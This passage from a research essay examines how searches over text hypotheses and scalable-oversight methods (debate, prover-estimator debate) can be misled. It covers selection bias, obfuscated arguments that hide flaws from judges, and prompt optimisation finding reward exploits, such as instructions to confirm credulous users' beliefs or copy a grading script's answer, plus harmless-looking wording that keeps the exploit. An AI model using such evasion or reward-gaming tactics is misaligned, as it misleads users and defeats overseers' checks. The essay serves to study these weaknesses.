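P(z′) / P(z) = P(z′ₖ | the rest of z) / P(zₖ | the rest of z).

Conditioning on all the other pieces was a mistake in Shah's formula for a whole text, but it is correct for a single edit. One judge can now answer the question, but has to consider the whole library.

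A search that makes one edit at a time can also get stuck. Suppose z contains the claims that huskies are cats and that huskies purr. People give the first claim a probability of 0.001. They give the second a probability of 0.9 if huskies are cats and 0.0001 if they aren't. Correcting either claim alone makes the text about nine times less plausible, because the two claims then conflict. Correcting both makes it about 1,100 times more plausible, a gain of 7.0 nats. A search that accepts only improvements would therefore keep both mistakes unless it tried correcting them together. Larger groups of false claims that support one another would be harder to remove.

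### What a thousandth of a nat is worth

Suppose D contains a million questions, and a new version of the library raises the log probability of each recorded answer by 0.001 nats, as when a probability rises from 0.9 to 0.9009. Over all of D, these gains add up to 1,000 nats, enough to outweigh a prior that is lower by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴.

If the new version has a million statements and the copies score each one 0.001 nats too low, the bias cancels the whole gain. If they score each one 0.001 nats too high, a version that predicts no better than the old one appears to be 1,000 nats better. Both errors happen only if the old version doesn't share the bias, so the danger comes from a bias that depends on how the text is written, which a search can change.

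The likelihood can also outweigh a correct prior. In the husky example, labellers gave the right label a probability of 0.95 under either rule. But it is easier to check whether the bottom of a picture is white than whether a dog looks like a wolf, so labellers using the snow rule might be more confident. If they gave the right label a probability of 0.99, the snow rule would gain 8.2 nats over the 200 photographs. It would then overcome its 6.9-nat disadvantage in the prior and win by 1.3 nats.

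A better hypothesis gives the wolf rule and adds that the huskies in D all happen to stand on snow. Suppose labellers give that coincidence a probability of one in a hundred and can use both facts to label the photographs with 0.99 confidence.

| Hypothesis | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf rule | −6.9 | −10.3 | −17.2 |
| Snow rule | −13.8 | −2.0 | −15.8 |
| Wolf rule, plus the fact that D shows snow | −11.5 | −2.0 | −13.5 |

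The third hypothesis scores highest, and people would know to ignore the grass in D*, but the search has to find that hypothesis first. With a million husky photographs instead of 200, an advantage of 0.000007 nats per photograph would outweigh the wolf rule's advantage under the prior, so leaving out such a detail would do even more harm.

### How the search selects errors in its favour

Scoring errors that average zero can still mislead a search, because the search keeps the text with the highest score. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good. Each has 1,000 statements of its own, and the scores of these statements have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. A candidate's total then has a standard deviation of 3.2 nats, and the highest of the 1,000 totals will be about 10 nats too high on average.

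A score that is a sum makes this worse, because the search can improve each term separately. Suppose every statement has ten equally plausible wordings, and the copies' scores for them differ only by random errors of 0.1 nats. The highest-scoring wording is about 0.15 nats too high on average. If the search picks that wording every time, a text of 1,000 statements scores about 154 nats too high, and one of a million about 154,000. Without this selection, errors of the same size typically put the total for a million statements off by only 100 nats.

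Fresh copies of the predictor can rescore the winning text, but that removes only the error that varies from run to run. People can catch errors that come from the predictor's weights by judging a sample of the selected statements themselves. A sample of 1,000 would reveal an average error of 0.15 nats. Developers can then retrain the predictor on those judgements, but the search will favour whatever errors the new predictor makes.

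Limiting the number of candidates would reduce the selection. *Imitative Generalisation* suggests that people could write hypotheses and a model could learn to write similar ones. This is meant to make the search easier, since plain text gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, but it might also avoid the need for a prior score. If the model proposed texts exactly in proportion to the human prior, developers could weight the proposals by their likelihood alone. The wolf rule would turn up about once in 1,000 proposals and the snow rule about once in a million, so 10,000 proposals would probably not include the snow rule.

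Proposing whole texts works only when the texts are short. No practical number of proposals would include a good library of a million statements, so the model would have to propose edits instead. To propose edits in the right proportions, it would have to estimate how plausible each edit is given the rest of the text, which is the judgement developers were trying to avoid.

The most serious errors come from how statements combine. In a lottery with a guaranteed winner, it is plausible of each ticket that it will lose, but these claims can't all be true. A judge can easily see why in this case, but the same problem occurs in arguments where nobody can see which claim is false.

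### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but were weak enough at physics to find the problems hard. Rule changes stopped several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous words, but one remained. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with so many steps that neither side could find the fatal flaw, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

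Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows its factors. An honest debater cites a test that shows the number isn't prime, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which one, they could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges until almost every claim is true.

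A judge might reject this argument because factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments were harder to reject because the honest ones were also long and depended on every step. Two honest arguments each had about 30 steps with less than half written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

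They also give a purely logical version, which shows how such an argument affects a summed score. Suppose F is false. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true in formal logic. So exactly one of the claims is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim in the same way using a new statement, so that exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and can keep splitting indefinitely.

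| Number of claims | Probability of each claim | Sum of the separate log scores, in nats | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.39 | −∞ |
| 4 | 0.75 | −1.15 | −∞ |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | −1.00 | −∞ |
| 1,048,576 | 0.999999 | −1.00 | −∞ |

Copies that score an argument's claims separately give it a total penalty of about one nat for a conclusion that is certainly false, however long the argument is. Suppose F is the snow rule, to which labellers give a probability of one in a million. The penalty is 13.8 nats if z states the rule openly, but only about one nat if z contains a million claims that imply it. This is less than the 6.9-nat penalty for stating the wolf rule openly. Copies that use z to label photographs could still recover the snow rule by combining the claims two at a time.

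Conditional scores solve this problem in principle. Barnes and Christiano let the honest debater say that A has a probability of 50 per cent and that "if A, then F" has a probability of zero given A. But with a million claims, the conditional scores stay close to zero nats for almost the whole text. A judge who takes the first half as true should still give the next claim a probability of about 0.999998. The probabilities fall noticeably only near the end, where judges have to consider nearly all the earlier claims.

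Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to find a flaw if it were wrong. The argument must therefore either be short or remain correct unless it has many flaws. They doubted that such arguments could justify every important decision. As one alternative, they suggested finding ways to trust what models learn from data, and they mentioned learning the prior as an approach. But if developers use debate to judge the prior P(z), obfuscated arguments can be a problem there too.

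Amplification has the same weakness. A reply under their post explains that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. Such a set leads to a wrong answer, but we can't always distinguish it from one that leads to a right answer without expanding the whole tree.

### Rewarding the opponent for reasonable doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which one model, the prover, defends an answer, and its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each step is to be false. In earlier debates, the opponent had to find the false step.

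1. The estimator says how likely the main claim is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules compare the probability these answers imply for the main claim with the estimator's earlier figure. The prover earns a reward if it correctly predicted whether the earlier figure was too high or too low, and loses if it predicted the wrong direction.
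5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the process repeats. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can assign each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover then has no good way to gain, because whichever subclaim it picks is probably true and the estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the next estimate is off by only 0.01. An honest prover can do better when the estimator is wrong, because it can identify the true subclaims.

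The proof requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Errors would have to affect a quarter of those favourable studies to overturn the majority, so the claim is 4-stable.

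Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest prover can answer all its subclaims and arrange them in a stable argument, its expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, where d is the number of levels in the argument. They also prove that if a prover is often wrong, some estimator can hold its average reward below that amount using only moderately more computation. The second result doesn't require stability, so a prover can't gain by lying with an unstable argument, but a truthful prover may lose if it has no stable argument to offer.

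The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the conditional probabilities of subclaims. Three researchers who joined the project found and corrected the error. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. It also limits how many subclaims the prover can offer at once, because the estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim.

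### Whether a prior score can be stable

The claim that every statement in z is true is about as unstable as a claim can be. If each of q subclaims has a probability ε of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the conclusion is wrong with probability qε, so ρ equals q. In a tree that repeatedly splits a million statements in half, ρ is 2 at each of 20 levels, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gives a useful signal. Here that is about a million debates, one per statement, so the method saves nothing over checking every statement. It saves work only when ρ is much smaller than q.

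The search, however, needs claims such as "this text's prior score is above −10,000 nats", rather than proof that every statement is true, and some such claims are more stable. The table treats a million conditional scores as direct subclaims and assumes each judgement is wrong by at most 0.1 nats.

| Claim about z | Fewest wrong judgements that could overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true | 1 | 1,000,000 |
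| The score is above a threshold, with 6.9 nats to spare | 69 | about 14,500 |
| The score is above a threshold, with 5,000 nats to spare | 50,000 | 20 |

Debate could therefore support a rough claim about the total much more easily than a claim precise enough to separate the wolf rule from the snow rule. Even the rough claim depends on the limit of 0.1 nats. A judge who gives a probability near one to a statement that deserves one in a million makes an error of 13.8 nats, which alone could overturn the second claim in the table.

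Local edits are a more promising use. If an edit changes the scores of eight statements, halving the set until one statement is left takes three levels, and the guaranteed reward is 1/16. A debate could feasibly compare two versions of such an edit. It would work poorly for an edit to a definition that 100,000 passages rely on, and judges most need help with edits of that kind.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes another way to get stability. Enough independent pieces of evidence for a claim can always form a stable argument, because most of them will still be right if a few are wrong. Several independent reasons to think that huskies have thick coats would make the score for that statement more reliable. But copies of one predictor don't give independent opinions, and one contradiction still makes the whole text false, however much evidence there is for each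 statement.

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment under that post, but she didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano started with. She would like a protocol that can tell when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw, as they would in a sound proof about prime numbers but not in a search for factors. Irving agreed. Barnes also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

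Barnes's criticism applies strongly to P(z), where the protocol would reject even correct arguments for high scores. That is a safe kind of error in a single debate, but a search would then favour texts that are easy to defend over more plausible ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could handle mathematical subclaims with computer-checked proofs and keep the debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This might help with the mathematical parts of a library.

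The guarantees also hold only on average over a fixed distribution of questions. A search keeps changing which texts the debates are about and moves towards texts that score higher than they should. Developers would have to keep retraining both debaters on the current candidates, as they do with the predictor.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked what happens if people's judgements are biased. The prover chooses the subclaims, so it could lead the debate to questions where people contradict themselves. The estimator would then lose either for disagreeing with the person or for being inconsistent. For example, a prover could exploit the forecasters who rated an invasion together with a diplomatic break as more likely than the break alone. Irving replied that systematic bias is a big issue and can make the full computation unsafe even without debate's shortcuts. Some protocols may resist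 some kinds of bias, but he didn't claim that this one does.

### An attempt to train the two debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game. The debates concerned multiple-choice questions about passages, often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as one-billion-parameter Llama models, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. The estimator learned from every round of debates, while the prover learned from every fifth.

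Neither model improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because a good strategy can exist that ordinary training can't find. They may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the prover could barely produce a coherent argument. Guan and Hou also acknowledge that they didn't test hidden flaws. Still, the result shows that a proof about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them, which matters for any plan to score a library this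 way.

### Searching over readable instructions

*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* gives some evidence about what a search over text finds. It uses GEPA, a method in which one model rewrites another's instructions after seeing that model's answers to training examples and their rewards. The search keeps the instructions that lead to the highest rewards.

Biddulph and colleagues deliberately put a flaw in each of their three reward functions:

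| Task | What the flawed reward encouraged |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint |
| Replies to users with false or speculative beliefs | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically |
| Building chains of linked words and criticising the result | Hiding weak links from the grader |

The search found these flaws and usually described them plainly. One set of instructions told the model to look through its memories of a user, decide whether the user was a sceptic or a believer, and debunk or confirm the user's suspicions accordingly. These instructions ran to a few hundred words, or roughly a hundred without the parts that didn't affect the reward.

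The search used no prior to score the whole text or its pieces. It selected instructions by reward alone, which is like choosing z by its likelihood and ignoring P(z). As we would expect, it found the equivalent of the snow rule.

The step closest to applying a prior came afterwards, when another language model deleted the instructions that described the exploits. The flawed reward then generally fell, while performance on the researchers' intended goal rose. This is some evidence that a judge can read a text and remove its bad parts, at least when the text is short and states them openly.

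But the deletions sometimes left behind wording that still caused some of the bad behaviour. In the multiple-choice task, where a fake grading script sometimes supplied the hint, the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the task with credulous users, advice to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model endorse the users' beliefs. Neither instruction openly tells the model to do anything wrong, so a judge scoring either one separately might accept it. Biddulph and colleagues think a person could probably catch such remnants by reading the whole prompt carefully, but nobody can read a whole library that way.

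The instructions may also leave out a bad habit that the model already has. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often omitted any criticism of its work even before the search began, so the instructions didn't need to tell it to. Learning the prior has a similar limit, because z needs to contain only what changes a reader's predictions. Scoring z therefore can't reveal a mistake that readers would make even without z.

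In these experiments, the judge removed bad instructions only after the search had finished. If the score had also penalised every instruction that looked like an exploit, the search would have favoured wordings that kept the effect but looked harmless.
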